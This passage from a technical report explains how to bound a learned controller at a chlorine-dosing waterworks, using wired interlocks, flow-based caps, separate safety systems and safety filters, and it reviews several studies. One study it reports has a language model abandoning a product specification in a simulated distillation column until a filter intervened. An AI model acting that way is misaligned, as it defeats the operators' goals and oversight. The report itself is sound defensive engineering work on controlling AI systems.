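| Switch wired into the pump's power supply | Dosing when no water is flowing | A stuck switch, or someone bridging it | A switch and some wiring |
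| Safety instrumented system | Unsafe water reaching the town, whatever the cause | A wrong trip point, a stuck valve, a fault common to its sensors | The most: separate analysers, logic and valve, tested for as long as they are in use |
| Interlock in the ordinary PLC | The same events, less reliably | PLC faults, programming errors, shared sensors | Programming and testing |
| Clamp or rate limit on the setpoint | Extreme or rapidly changing requests | A false flow reading, a change in the water | A few lines of code and some lost savings |
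| Selector with a constraint loop | Gradual movement towards a bound | A slow or false measurement, poor tuning | An extra analyser and time spent tuning |
| Check in the learned controller's software | Many bad requests before they leave | A fault or update in the same software | Little, but it earns no credit as a limit |

### A dose cap that follows the flow

Programmers often put a clamp on the pump command, because the pump is what the PLC drives. Suppose a plant limits hypochlorite dosing to 2.25 kilograms of chlorine an hour. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, that limit allows a dose of 4.5 mg/L, enough for very dirty water. When the flow drops to 100 cubic metres an hour at night, the same limit allows 22.5 mg/L, more than five times the upper bound.

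The cap therefore has to follow the flow:

maximum feed in kilograms an hour = 0.0045 × flow in cubic metres an hour

At 100 cubic metres an hour, the pump may now feed only 0.45 kilograms of chlorine an hour. This cap alone doesn't keep the residual within its upper bound, because water that consumes 0.3 mg/L would leave the tank with 4.2 mg/L of chlorine, so the works still needs the high-chlorine interlock. Lowering the cap to 4.0 mg/L would keep the residual within the bound as long as the flow reading is right, but would leave less chlorine for treating dirty water.

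A cap that follows the flow also depends on the flow meter. If the meter sticks at 500 while the true flow is 100, the formula again allows 2.25 kilograms an hour. The works can fit a second meter and calculate the cap from the lower of the two readings. If one meter then fails and reads low, the cap may leave the water with too little chlorine, and the low-chlorine interlock has to respond.

Dosing must stop when the flow stops. A pump feeding 2.25 kilograms an hour into 10 cubic metres of standing water would bring it to 225 mg/L in an hour, and the next start would push that water into the tank. The formula gives a cap of zero at zero flow, but a meter may show a small flow when there is none, which is a good reason to put the stop in the wiring as well as in the program.

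### Pumps, tanks and wiring

US rules on chemical feed already require much of this. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Feed Equipment and Chemical Storage*, amended in 2023, requires feed rates proportional to flow. At automatically operated plants, the feeders must be wired to the well or service pump so that they can't run without it. The Mississippi State Department of Health requires fluoride pumps to be wired in series with the water pump's circuit, so that both lose power together, and recommends a flow switch or pressure device where water flows by gravity. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires a no-flow switch on every solution feeder.

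These rules predate learned controllers but suit them well. A pump without power stays off, whatever setpoint it receives. HSE also considers it normally practicable for a trip to act directly on the contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor. It advises caution about programmable motor controls because their failures are hard to predict. A modern dosing pump may have its own computer and network address, so sending it a stop message is weaker protection than cutting its power.

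Many US states draw on the Ten States Standards, whose current edition dates from 2022, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* page. The 2012 edition, which the department keeps in its archive, requires a plant's plans to state the maximum and minimum feed range of its equipment. For a learned controller, these are the first limits to check because they bound the dose even if all the plant's software fails.

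Pump size alone cannot provide the dose limit at the chlorine works. To keep the dose below 4.0 mg/L at the lowest flow, the pump could feed at most 0.4 kilograms of chlorine an hour. At full flow, which is five times higher, that would give only 0.8 mg/L, and the works normally needs 1.3. No single pump size can both prevent overdosing at low flow and supply enough chlorine at full flow. Pump size also limits only the volume of solution fed, so the maximum mass of chlorine depends on the solution's strength. A pump that can deliver 22.5 litres an hour feeds at most 2.25 kilograms of chlorine an hour from a solution of 100 grams per litre, but 2.8 kilograms an hour if a delivery arrives at 125 grams per litre.

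A day tank holds about one day's supply of a chemical, and staff refill it from bulk storage. The American Dental Association's *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) describes it as the most reliable protection against overfeeding fluoride, because the pump can't add more in 24 hours than the tank contains. According to the Indian Health Service, an overfeed at Hooper Bay, Alaska, in May 1992 made an estimated 296 people ill and killed one. The Illinois rule forbids automating the refill, so no controller can lift this limit.

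For chlorine, the day tank mainly limits how long an overdose lasts. The tank holds a day's supply, which is 15.6 kilograms at full flow and a dose of 1.3 mg/L. A pump stuck at 2.25 kilograms an hour would take almost seven hours to empty it, and at the lowest flow the dose would be 22.5 mg/L the whole time. Liquid can also siphon past a stopped pump, so Illinois requires a vacuum relief, an air gap or anti-siphon device, or discharge at a point of positive pressure.

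### Clamps, rate limits and selectors

The PLC can also limit the setpoint before the dosing loop uses it. A floor of 1.15 mg/L would leave 0.85 mg/L at the outlet when the water consumes 0.3 mg/L. It would reject both of the low doses from the hazard study, the 0.6 mg/L caused by an incorrect assessment of the water and the 0.8 mg/L caused by a misleading analyser reading. After a storm, when consumption rises to 0.8 mg/L, the same floor would leave only 0.35 mg/L. A fixed clamp blocks extreme setpoints, but it doesn't adjust to changes in the water, so a dose within its limits may still be unsuitable.

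A rate limit of 0.1 mg/L per five-minute step would allow only very small swings from the controller that alternated between 0.5 and 2.1 mg/L. It would also make a justified rise from 1.3 to 1.8 mg/L take 25 minutes, which is one reason to let a supervisor suspend the limit. The limit should apply to the dose setpoint, not the pump speed, because the pump must speed up quickly when the flow rises.

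A selector handles changing water better. A simple feedback loop, called the constraint loop, continuously calculates the dose needed to stay away from a bound, and the selector compares that dose with the learned controller's output. Suppose the storm has raised consumption to 0.8 mg/L and the learned controller's output is still 1.3 mg/L. A constraint loop with a target of 0.9 mg/L at the outlet calculates a dose of 1.7 mg/L. A high selector passes the larger value to the pump, and the learned controller regains control once its output exceeds the loop's. For the upper bound, a second constraint loop feeds a low selector, which passes the smaller value.

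When the two selectors conflict, the one nearer the pump determines the dose. If the analyser for the lower bound fails to zero, its constraint loop will keep increasing its chlorine dose signal. If the low selector is last, the upper loop can still limit the dose, provided it uses a different analyser.

The constraint loop has to measure chlorine near the dosing point, since a loop on the tank outlet would react more than half an hour late. Programmers must also prevent windup. Ordinary loops accumulate past error, and an unselected loop can accumulate so much that it takes control far too late or keeps it far too long. Programmers usually prevent this by making the unselected loop track the dose in use.

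An ordinary PLC can run all of these functions, and they can keep the water flowing during faults that would otherwise cause a trip. But because they share that PLC with the dosing loop, they count as part of the normal control system in the risk calculation.

### Checks inside the learned controller

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early Google design that checked actions both inside the AI system and outside it. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, along with any that broke constraints written by the data-centre operators. It then sent the best remaining actions to the site, where the local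 control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

Google called this two-layer verification. Only the local check could be a non-overridable limit in this report's sense, because the first check ran within the AI system. Gamble and Gao also listed automatic failover, a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes, and conventional rules as a backup. They reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, even though Google had deliberately narrowed the operating range, which reduced the savings. They did not report how often the local system rejected an action, so the post describes a sensible structure but is weak evidence of how much the local check contributed.

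The structure is also easier to use in a data centre than in a waterworks. Reverting to conventional cooling uses more energy, but a waterworks that reverts to conventional control may already have unsafe water in its tank.

RLCore, a company that sells reinforcement learning for water plants, offers a similar set of protections. Its *Safety Guardrails* lists ranges for setpoints, limits on the change per step, limits on process variables, alarms to operators and an on-off button. The vendor's description includes no test results and does not specify which computer enforces each limit, so a buyer should ask. A setpoint range in the plant's PLC can pass all four tests for a non-overridable limit, but the same range in the supplier's program fails the first. The on-off button depends on somebody noticing a problem. A limit on a process variable such as the chlorine residual needs the most explanation.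 No program can clamp a measurement, so the supplier has to specify what happens to the dose when the measurement approaches its limit.

Checks inside the controller are still useful because they reduce how often the outer limits have to act, and they can use information the PLC lacks, such as the controller's uncertainty. More elaborate versions use a model of the plant to correct each action.

### Limits in the input and output hardware

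All the PLC functions described so far depend on the PLC itself working correctly. *Smart I/O Modules for Mitigating Cyber-Physical Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Pearce, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2020) moves the check further down, to the modules that convert the PLC's commands into electrical signals. It proposes new hardware for these modules, containing small enforcement programs that stand between the controller and the plant and prevent the controller from causing physical damage. The researchers tested the approach on several benchmarks and reported very little overhead.

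The abstract of Sandia National Laboratories' *Backplane filtering and firewalls* describes a related patented device. It connects to the backplane, the circuit through which a controller's modules communicate, and passes on only signals it has validated. When it detects an impermissible signal, it runs its own model of the control logic.

Both designs are meant for controllers that hackers have taken over, but they would apply the same check to a bad command from a learned policy. At the chlorine works, an output module could refuse any pump command above 0.0045 times the flow. It would keep doing so after a bad PLC update, which might disable a clamp in the PLC program. A false flow signal would still defeat it. Both designs have also been tested on benchmarks rather than over years of service in a damp dosing room, so for now a wired flow switch and a separate safety system are better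 proven.

### Separation under IEC 61511

The low-chlorine interlock at the chlorine works must meet SIL 2, so it belongs in a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 requires designers to consider separating the whole function (sensors, logic, final devices and wiring) from normal control. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives five reasons for separation. Separation reduces shared failures, leaves engineers free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to assess, improves security and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

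Being free to change the controller matters most when it is a learned one. The Association notes that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems, and a controller that retrains every week changes even more often. If its supporting code shares a processor with the interlock, plant staff have to show after each change that the interlock still works as before. They rarely have to do this when the processors are separate.

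The Association describes four arrangements, from fully separate to fully shared:

- **Air-gapped:** the two systems have no data connection, and often come from different suppliers.
- **Interfaced:** a simple data link connects two otherwise separate systems.
- **Integrated:** separate processors share a network and sometimes the engineers' workstation.
- **Common:** control and safety programs run in the same logic unit, though it may contain separate processors for each.

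The common arrangement can have safety certification, and it was still rare in 2017. The Association accepts that it has advantages in some circumstances, but considers independence harder to demonstrate and expects extra technical and organisational measures. It also warns that integration increases security risks. The interfaced arrangement is a good choice for a small works adding a learned controller. The safety system can send out its readings for display and comparison, and the link need not carry commands back.

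A shared workstation can undo much of this separation, because anyone who can edit both programs from it can change the limit. The Association prefers separate engineers for the two systems and wants separate documents and test procedures. Few small waterworks employ two control engineers, so a contractor may have to maintain the safety system. Ideally, that contractor would not also supply the learned controller.

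### When two layers are really one

In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several protections. Suppose the works adds a safety filter, which checks each proposed dose against a model of the plant. The filter's software fails one time in ten, the interlock's logic or valve fails one time in a hundred, and each relies on an analyser that gives it a misleading reading one time in a hundred.

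With separate analysers, the filter fails 10.9 per cent of the time and the interlock 2 per cent, so both fail about 0.2 per cent of the time. If they share one analyser, its fault makes both fail, and the combined figure rises fivefold to 1.1 per cent. The filter still helps with other faults, but the two provide only one layer of protection against a false reading, and the risk calculation should count them as one.

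Sensors are the most obvious shared component, but there are others. Three analysers may draw from the same sample pump or run on the same power supply. One technician may calibrate all of them with the same stale reference solution on the same morning. The works could give each analyser its own sample line and stagger the calibrations by a week or more, which costs little. HSE also warns that redundant processors of the same design are "extremely vulnerable" to common-mode failure, so a second copy of a learned controller adds little protection, because both copies will probably make the same mistake.

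A learned controller may itself cause the shared error. Many continuous chlorine analysers respond mainly to hypochlorous acid, the form of chlorine that dominates at low pH. If a works calibrates them at pH 7.5 and a controller that also sets pH lowers it to 7.0, they may read about 40 per cent too high. All three analysers would then show a true residual of 0.59 mg/L as about 0.82 mg/L, and two-out-of-three voting would not catch the error. Analysers with pH compensation reduce the error but need a reliable pH reading. The works could also include one reagent-based analyser, which is less sensitive to pH but slower, so the trip point would have to allow for the extra delay.

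The control system can use its own analyser near the dosing point and leave the outlet analysers to the interlock. Comparing the two sets of readings, as HSE recommends for protective measurements, gives an early sign that one is wrong. The comparison has to allow for the time the water spends in the tank.

### What the plant does after the limit acts

Cutting power is a safe response only if the plant is safe without it. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating a pipe, from active protection, which has to keep something running. A chemical reactor that generates its own heat may need cooling water or an injection of inhibitor after a trip, so the safety function includes the pumps and power that deliver them. HSE advises measuring such services directly. For example, an agitator that has lost its blades still turns at full speed, but its torque falls. Similarly, a meter on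 the hypochlorite line is better evidence of dosing than the pump's speed. The choice is easier at a sewage works, which can usually respond to high ammonia by supplying more air, although this uses some extra electricity.

At the chlorine works, the response depends on what has failed. If the learned controller stops responding or keeps hitting its clamps, the PLC hands dosing to the fallback controller and the water keeps flowing. Nothing is yet wrong with the water, so this can happen often without harm.

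If the residual at the outlet is too low, the interlock closes the outlet and stops the town's supply pumps. The inlet flow must also stop, or the tank will overflow. When it stops, the wired interlock stops the dosing. An overdose requires the same sequence, because switching off only the hypochlorite would still send a tank full of overchlorinated water to the town, followed by undosed water.

The 2012 edition of the Ten States Standards similarly requires an aeration tower's controls to turn off the incoming water if a sensor detects no air flow. It also requires the plant to have an acceptable alternative supply during interruptions.

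For the chlorine works, that supply could be a reservoir of treated water. A reservoir holding 2,000 cubic metres would last four hours at full demand. After fixing the fault, operators have to send the tank's contents to waste while refilling it with properly dosed water. In the five-compartment model, replacing 95 per cent of the old water takes about 110 minutes at full flow, which leaves just over two hours to find and repair the fault. Operators also have to remove the chlorine from the waste water before it reaches a river, because chlorine kills fish.

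With only one hour of storage, the town would run out of water before the tank was ready. A plant in that position should add storage, a second tank or a connection to another supply before it lets a learned controller set the dose.

The same reserve determines what the outlet valve should do in a power cut. A spring that closes the valve when power fails follows the usual fail-safe principle, but every brief power cut would stop the supply. A battery can keep the analysers, logic and valve working through short interruptions, so the valve closes only when the battery runs low or the interlock trips.

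After someone resets the trip, the plant should restart under the fallback controller, because flows will be unusual and the tank only partly flushed for the first few hours. The learned controller probably encountered such conditions rarely or never in training. An operator can return dosing to the learned controller once the residual has been steady for several hours and staff know what caused the trip.

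## Safety filters that correct the controller's actions

A safety filter uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of each action the learned controller proposes. It passes the action unchanged if the predicted result is acceptable and otherwise substitutes another. Its decision can therefore depend on the state of the water, unlike a fixed clamp in the PLC, which always allows the same doses. The filter sits between the learned controller and the PLC, so the clamps and the outlet interlock still apply to whatever it sends.

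### States from which the plant can stay safe

A plant can be within all its limits but already certain to break one. If a tank is a centimetre from overflowing and its inlet valve takes ten minutes to close, the level is still acceptable, but no action can stop the tank from overflowing. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines safety in terms of sets of states from which the plant can meet its limits at all future times.

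A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if a plant that starts in the set stays in it. It is control invariant if every state in it has at least one available action that keeps the next state in the set:

for every x in S, there is an action u in U such that f(x, u) is in S

Here x is the state of the plant, U is the set of actions the equipment can carry out, and f is the model that gives the next state. A filter needs a control invariant set that lies within the plant's limits.

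For the chlorine works, suppose the designer uses a very simple model with ten-minute steps:

next residual = 0.8 × present residual + 0.2 × (dose − chlorine demand)

Chlorine demand is the amount of chlorine the water consumes. Under a constant dose, the residual gradually approaches the dose minus the demand. The designer wants the filter to keep the residual at 0.90 mg/L or more, a little above the alert level of 0.85 mg/L.

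Holding the residual at 0.90 mg/L takes a dose equal to the demand plus 0.90 mg/L. The PLC caps the dose at 4.5 mg/L, so the residuals of 0.90 mg/L and above form a control invariant set for any demand up to 3.6 mg/L. If a partly blocked dosing line limits the dose to 2.0 mg/L, the set is invariant only for demands up to 1.1 mg/L. A blockage can therefore make the 0.90 mg/L floor impossible to guarantee, even though nobody has changed it.

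Given a set S, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the learned controller proposed, u_L:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to u in U and f(x, u) in S

If the proposed action already satisfies the conditions, the filter passes it unchanged. When the controller sets only one quantity, such as a dose, the filter sets a minimum and maximum that change with the state of the plant. When the controller sets several quantities, the closest permitted action depends on how the designer scales them. For example, a filter for chlorine and pH could restore disinfection by raising chlorine or lowering pH, and the weights in the distance formula determine which it changes more.

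The most thorough way to find S is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which starts from the states that break a limit and works backwards to find every state that must lead to one of them. It gives the largest possible safe set, but it needs a grid over all the states. A five-compartment model of the contact tank with 100 grid values for each compartment would have ten billion grid points. The four designs below avoid that calculation.

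### Projection onto a constraint set

In the simplest design, the engineer writes the limits as functions of the present state and the proposed action, and the filter solves:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0

This projects the proposed action onto the set of permitted ones. It suits limits that an action meets or breaks immediately, such as a requirement that boilers and heat pumps together produce the heat a site is using. The functions g must be accurate, and there must always be a permitted action at the next step. The projection checks this second condition only if the designer has built it into g.

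At the chlorine works, suppose the next residual must be at least 0.90, the present residual is 1.00 and the demand is 1.0. A dose of 1.5 gives 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × (1.5 − 1.0) = 0.90, so the filter allows it. If the controller proposes 1.5 again ten minutes later, the filter has to raise the dose to 1.9 to keep the residual at 0.90. The filter makes the whole correction in one step, when the residual is already at its minimum and there is no margin for error.

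### Barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the filter act earlier. It assigns each state a margin h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how much of the margin one step may use:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) × h(present state)

The fraction s is greater than 0 and at most 1. With s at 1, the plant may use the whole margin in one step, as in the projection example, and with s at 0.5 it may use half. Smaller values give earlier and gentler corrections but keep the plant further from its limit, and savings often come from running close to that limit.

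Finding a valid h is difficult for a plant with many interacting limits. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) derives one directly from a control invariant set. For each state, the method calculates the scaling factor that would put the edge of the set exactly at that state. A state 80 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge has a scaling factor of 0.8 and a margin of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. The method needs a linear model and convex limits, which are limits where any point on a straight line between two acceptable states is also acceptable. Existing algorithms can compute invariant sets for such plants.

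The rule also applies when the plant has left the safe set. If h is −0.2 and s is 0.5, the next value must be at least −0.1, so each step must at least halve the violation. To guarantee that the plant can do this, Wabersich and colleagues shrink a larger set that can absorb disturbances and use the result as the safe set.

### A barrier filter with the wrong chlorine demand

For the chlorine works, h is the residual minus 0.90. With s at 0.5 and the model above, the barrier condition reduces to one line:

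lowest permitted dose = demand + 2.25 − 1.5 × residual

An ordinary PLC can calculate this without any optimisation software. In the example, the filter assumes a demand of 1.0 and the current residual is 1.00, so the margin is 0.10. The learned controller again proposes 1.5 mg/L, which would use up the whole margin. The filter raises the dose to 1.75 mg/L, at which its model predicts a residual of 0.95.

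Now suppose the true demand is 1.4, because the river has carried in more organic matter than the filter assumes.

| Time | Actual residual | Dose the filter orders | Residual the model predicts ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1.00 mg/L | 1.75 mg/L | 0.95 mg/L |
| 10 minutes | 0.87 mg/L | 1.945 mg/L | 0.885 mg/L |
| 20 minutes | 0.805 mg/L | The interlock has tripped | |

The filter applied its rule correctly at both steps, but the residual still fell below the separate trip point of 0.82 mg/L. Without the trip, the residual would have settled at 0.74 mg/L. The error in demand lowers the residual by 0.08 mg/L at every step, and the filter's rule corrects only half of the shortfall each time.

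The value of s also affects that recovery. If the filter had to make up the whole shortfall at each step, the residual would settle at 0.82 instead of 0.74. A designer can let the plant use half the margin per step when it is above the floor but require it to make up the whole shortfall in one step when it is below.

A filter designed for any demand up to 1.4 would have set the dose to 2.15 mg/L at the first step. This gives a residual of 0.95 if the true demand is 1.4, as intended, and 1.03 if it is 1.0. The extra protection uses more chlorine, because at a demand of 1.0 the filter keeps the residual from settling below 1.06 mg/L, even if the learned controller could safely hold 0.90. At full flow, the difference is 80 grams of chlorine an hour, or nearly 2 kilograms a day.

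The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only while the plant stays within the errors that the designer allowed for. The designer has to judge that allowance from records of how high the river water's demand has gone, and more precise mathematics cannot replace those records. The interlock has to remain in place behind the filter because it acts on the measured residual and needs no estimate of demand.

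A filter can also use prediction errors to update its demand estimate, within limits. After the first step, the residual was 0.08 below the prediction, and dividing by 0.2 gives a demand error of 0.4. A filter that made this correction would have set the dose to 2.345 mg/L at the second step and held the residual at 0.885. But if the analyser starts to read too high, the measured residual will exceed the prediction, and the same correction would lower the demand estimate and cut the dose. To limit this, the designer can let the estimate rise freely but never fall below a fixed minimum.

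The one-line formula also relies on the analyser. If the analyser reads 0.5 mg/L too high, as in the hazard study, the minimum permitted dose falls by 0.75 mg/L.

### Predictive filters that keep a backup plan

The simple model treats the contact tank as a single mixed volume, so it leaves out the delay before a new dose affects the outlet. In the more realistic model with five compartments, less than 1 per cent of a dose change has reached the outlet after ten minutes at full flow. A barrier filter that checked the outlet only one step ahead would have to change the dose by an absurd amount to affect the outlet in time. To avoid this, the designer could include all five compartments in the invariant set or use a filter that predicts further ahead.

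A predictive safety filter plans T steps into the future:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖²

subject to:

- x₀ = the measured state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every step i from 0 to T − 1
- x_T is in S_f

S_f is a small invariant set in which a simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely. For the chlorine works, it could consist of states in which every compartment contains nearly the right residual and the dose is steady. The filter passes a proposed dose if it can find a series of later doses that keeps the outlet within its limits and brings the tank to such a state. Otherwise, it changes the proposed dose as little as possible to make such a series possible.

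The filter carries out only the first action and solves the problem again at the next step. If the model is exact, the new problem always has a solution, because the rest of the previous plan is still valid and the simple controller can extend it by one step. Schoellig and colleagues describe the main advantage as needing only the small set S_f in advance, with the filter planning the rest online.

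To allow for model error, designers tighten the limits with each step of the plan. In the single-tank model, a demand 0.4 mg/L higher than assumed lowers the residual by 0.08 after one step, 0.14 after two, and eventually by 0.40. A fixed plan that must keep the true residual above 0.90 would therefore need a target of 0.98 after the first step and nearly 1.30 at the end of a long horizon. More elaborate filters reduce this margin by assuming that later doses will respond to measurements, since the plant would not really keep to a fixed plan for two hours while the residual fell.

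The model itself may be learned, which adds another risk. An optimiser searching for a permitted plan can find one that passes only because the model is wrong there. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this with several neural networks trained on the same data. When the networks disagree, the data probably say little about that state and action. For each measured quantity, the filter calculates:

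certainty = ordinary process variation ÷ (ordinary process variation + disagreement between networks)

The filter averages the result over all the quantities and rejects any plan that would take the plant into conditions where the average is below a chosen threshold. This keeps the plant close to conditions in the data. However, networks trained on the same biased analyser readings could agree with one another and still be wrong.

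The filter also uses the same model as the learning algorithm. This is efficient, but retraining then changes both the controller and the filter that checks it. The filter would not count as a non-overridable limit, because the learning process can alter what it permits. A plant could solve this by giving the filter its own frozen copy of the model and updating that copy only through change control.

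### Switching to a fallback controller

Engineers call the fourth design Simplex. It has a complex controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that they do trust, and a monitor that chooses between them:

if f(x, u_L) is in R, apply u_L; otherwise apply the fallback controller's action

The fallback controller can keep the plant within its limits only from states in R, so the monitor has to switch to it before the plant leaves R. One way to check whether the plant will still be in R is to simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and see whether the plant exceeds a limit. Schoellig and colleagues call this model predictive shielding and describe it as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter.

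Switching needs no optimisation, and staff can test the fallback controller by itself over many years, but the corrections are coarser than the barrier filter's. With a residual of 1.00 and a demand of 1.0, a fallback that aims for 1.0 mg/L would replace the proposed 1.5 with 2.0, whereas the barrier filter would set 1.75. The plant can also flip back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback if the learned controller keeps proposing an action just outside what the monitor accepts. Keeping the fallback in control for a minimum period, perhaps an hour at the chlorine works, prevents this.

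### Tests on physical equipment

Two of the filters in these studies have run on hardware. The one tested on the setup most like a waterworks came from Aalborg University, where researchers built a small-scale water distribution network in a laboratory. The conference paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (2021) introduced a policy supervisor that predicts the trajectory with a simple linear model and substitutes a safe action if the prediction crosses a limit. Ledesma (2022) developed the supervisor further in a thesis of the same title.

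The learned controller set the flow from a pumping station to a network with an elevated tank. The supervisor predicted the tank level one step ahead. It treated every level within the limits as safe, on the assumption that the pump was strong enough to correct any problem in one step. This assumption is reasonable for a tank level, but it would fail for the outlet of a chlorine contact tank.

The later version combined a rough physical model with a statistical model that learned the errors of the first one. The statistical model also gave a standard deviation σ, and the supervisor used it to tighten the limits:

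lowest level + K × σ ≤ predicted level ≤ highest level − K × σ

A larger K makes the supervisor more cautious. In the laboratory, Ledesma deliberately started with a poor model, based on guesses at the tank's dimensions and average demand, and used random data in the statistical part. The supervisor intervened often during the first three hours, while its predictions were uncertain, and later only near the limits. From about the sixth hour, the level moved towards its target and then stayed within the limits. The later interventions concerned turnover, a measure of how quickly the tank's water is replaced, and the supervisor's estimate of turnover contained a scaling error.

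The experiment is useful evidence because the model was wrong at the start, as it often would be in a real plant. But two details of the method would be unacceptable for a chlorine dose. If K × σ exceeds half the distance between the limits, no level can satisfy both conditions, so the method sets K to zero and relies on the prediction alone, which removes the safety margin when the model is least certain. A waterworks should switch to the fallback controller at that point. The published algorithm also adds a random exploration term to the supervisor's safe action, so the command sent to the pump differs slightly from the one the supervisor calculated.

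In the other hardware test, Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch used their barrier filter to keep an electric motor's currents within limits when the desired voltage changed suddenly. They solved the optimisation problem for all possible cases in advance, which gave a table of 127 regions with a simple formula for each. Reducing s from 1 to 0.2 made the corrections earlier and smoother, as expected from the theory.

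An inner control loop kept the motor inside the safe set, so the hardware test did not test recovery from outside it. Wabersich and colleagues tested recovery only in simulation, on a chain of five inverted pendulums with ten states. The filter brought the chain back into the safe set even though the controller's requests were random. The simulated pendulums followed the same kind of linear model as the filter, but water treatment is often nonlinear.

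### Tests in simulation

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of filter on a simulated site with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, batteries and heat storage. Every 15 minutes, the filter checked whether the controller's proposed action would keep heat production within 15 per cent of demand. When an action failed, one filter replaced it with the nearest permitted action, another switched to a simple priority rule, and the third rejected actions until the controller proposed one that passed.

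| Filter | Heat mismatch before training | Heat mismatch after training | Performance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.0% | 21.0% | 100% |
| Projection | 15.6% | 10.4% | 104.0% |
| Switching to a fallback | 7.0% | 10.1% | 102.9% |
| Asking again | 15.0% | 10.0% | 98.2% |

The performance figures combine energy cost with how well the site met its heat demand, and higher is better. All three filters greatly reduced the mismatch, and two also improved performance slightly. Switching had the lowest mismatch before training because the fallback rule made most of the decisions at that stage. Projection exceeded the 15 per cent limit because it used linear approximations of the equipment, while the other two used more accurate functions fitted to data.

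Ceusters and colleagues say the switching and asking-again methods guarantee hard constraints. The figures are averages over five runs, so they cannot show by themselves that the limit held at every step. The guarantee also depends on the constraint functions. When the researchers replaced two of the fitted functions with simpler equations, the untrained controller's mismatch under switching rose from 7.0 to 7.6 per cent. They suggest compensating for such errors by tightening the limit that the filter checks.

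A microgrid for a remote village is more like a waterworks, because in both a wrong decision can leave people without a service and some equipment starts slowly. In *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (2026), Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues study a microgrid with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. They give each device its own filter and add others for limits that involve several devices.

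A generator needs three minutes to warm up and five to cool down, so the plant can be unable to respond for up to eight minutes. Before accepting a start or stop command, the top-level filter simulates the next nine minutes twice, using a fallback policy that keeps trying to start a generator. In the first simulation, demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record, while the battery discharges as fast as it can. In the second, wind and demand stay constant, but the battery and generators may not use their emergency reserves. If either simulation shows a power shortage, the filter substitutes the most similar command that avoids it.

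In a test using 100 days of real demand and wind data, the learned controller used 24 per cent less fuel than the rule now used in industry, with similar battery wear, and broke none of the constraints. However, the devices were simulated, and the filter's models received their exact state. The guarantee holds only if the models are accurate and demand changes no faster than it has on record. The study is good evidence for the filter's logic and for the value of planning against historical extremes, but it did not test the kind of model error that made the chlorine filter fail.

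Frauenknecht and colleagues tested their uncertainty-aware filter on a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone. It allowed considerably fewer violations during learning than an earlier filter based on neural networks, and the filtered controllers performed about as well as unfiltered ones. For the cart, the full theory predicted a range of outcomes that contained the results of all 100,000 simulated runs, but this test required knowing constants that are often unknown in practice.

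The paper filters actions with a version that uses a simpler uncertainty calculation, and it acknowledges that this breaks the formal guarantee. It also reports that the solver converges slowly, and it leaves hardware to future work. A supplier who cites this kind of result should therefore explain whether the product uses the version with the formal guarantee or the version that was tested.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, used a filter to check a large language model's decisions. Every five minutes, the model proposed purity setpoints for a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. The filter copied the simulated plant, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the new setpoints and checked nine constraints. If the copy violated any of them, or the run failed to finish, the filter kept the last setpoints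 it had accepted.

In some runs without the filter, the language model abandoned the product specification. The filter cut the accumulated control error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.8, but it did not correct the failure, because repeating an old setpoint does not bring the product back to specification. A one-line change to the model's instructions prevented the failure in all ten test runs, where it had previously occurred in six. The new instructions are a better remedy for this failure, but they do not limit what else the language model might do.

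Of the filter's 590 interventions in a larger test, 534 happened because the product specification was exactly on a safety limit, which left a well-behaved controller aiming for the specification with no acceptable action. Rosenthal also counts 318 harmful proposals that the filter corrected, so the two groups appear to overlap. At the chlorine works, the learned controller's target is therefore best kept well above the filter's floor. A target of 1.0 mg/L leaves some room above a floor of 0.90 mg/L, but a target of 0.90 mg/L would make the filter intervene almost continuously.

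The filter in this study predicted the plant's behavior using an exact copy of the plant, except that it assumed a constant feed. Results on a real column would depend on how closely the simulation matched it. The case for using the language model was mixed. It handled target changes away from normal conditions better than a conventional predictive controller, but produced about ten times the error when the feed was disturbed.

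### When no action is permitted

The filter problem sometimes has no solution. If a partly blocked dosing line limits the chlorine dose to 2.0 mg/L and the demand is 1.4 mg/L, the filter cannot hold a residual of 0.90 mg/L, because that would require a dose of 2.3 mg/L. At 2.0 mg/L, the residual in the simple model falls from 0.90 to 0.84 mg/L in ten minutes and to 0.79 mg/L in twenty.

Limits applied after the filter can have the same effect. The PLC's rate limit lets the dose setpoint rise by only 0.2 mg/L in ten minutes. If the last setpoint was 1.5 mg/L and the filter outputs 2.15, the pump receives 1.7. The filter's model therefore has to include the rate limit. The filter will then find more situations with no solution, but early enough to act.

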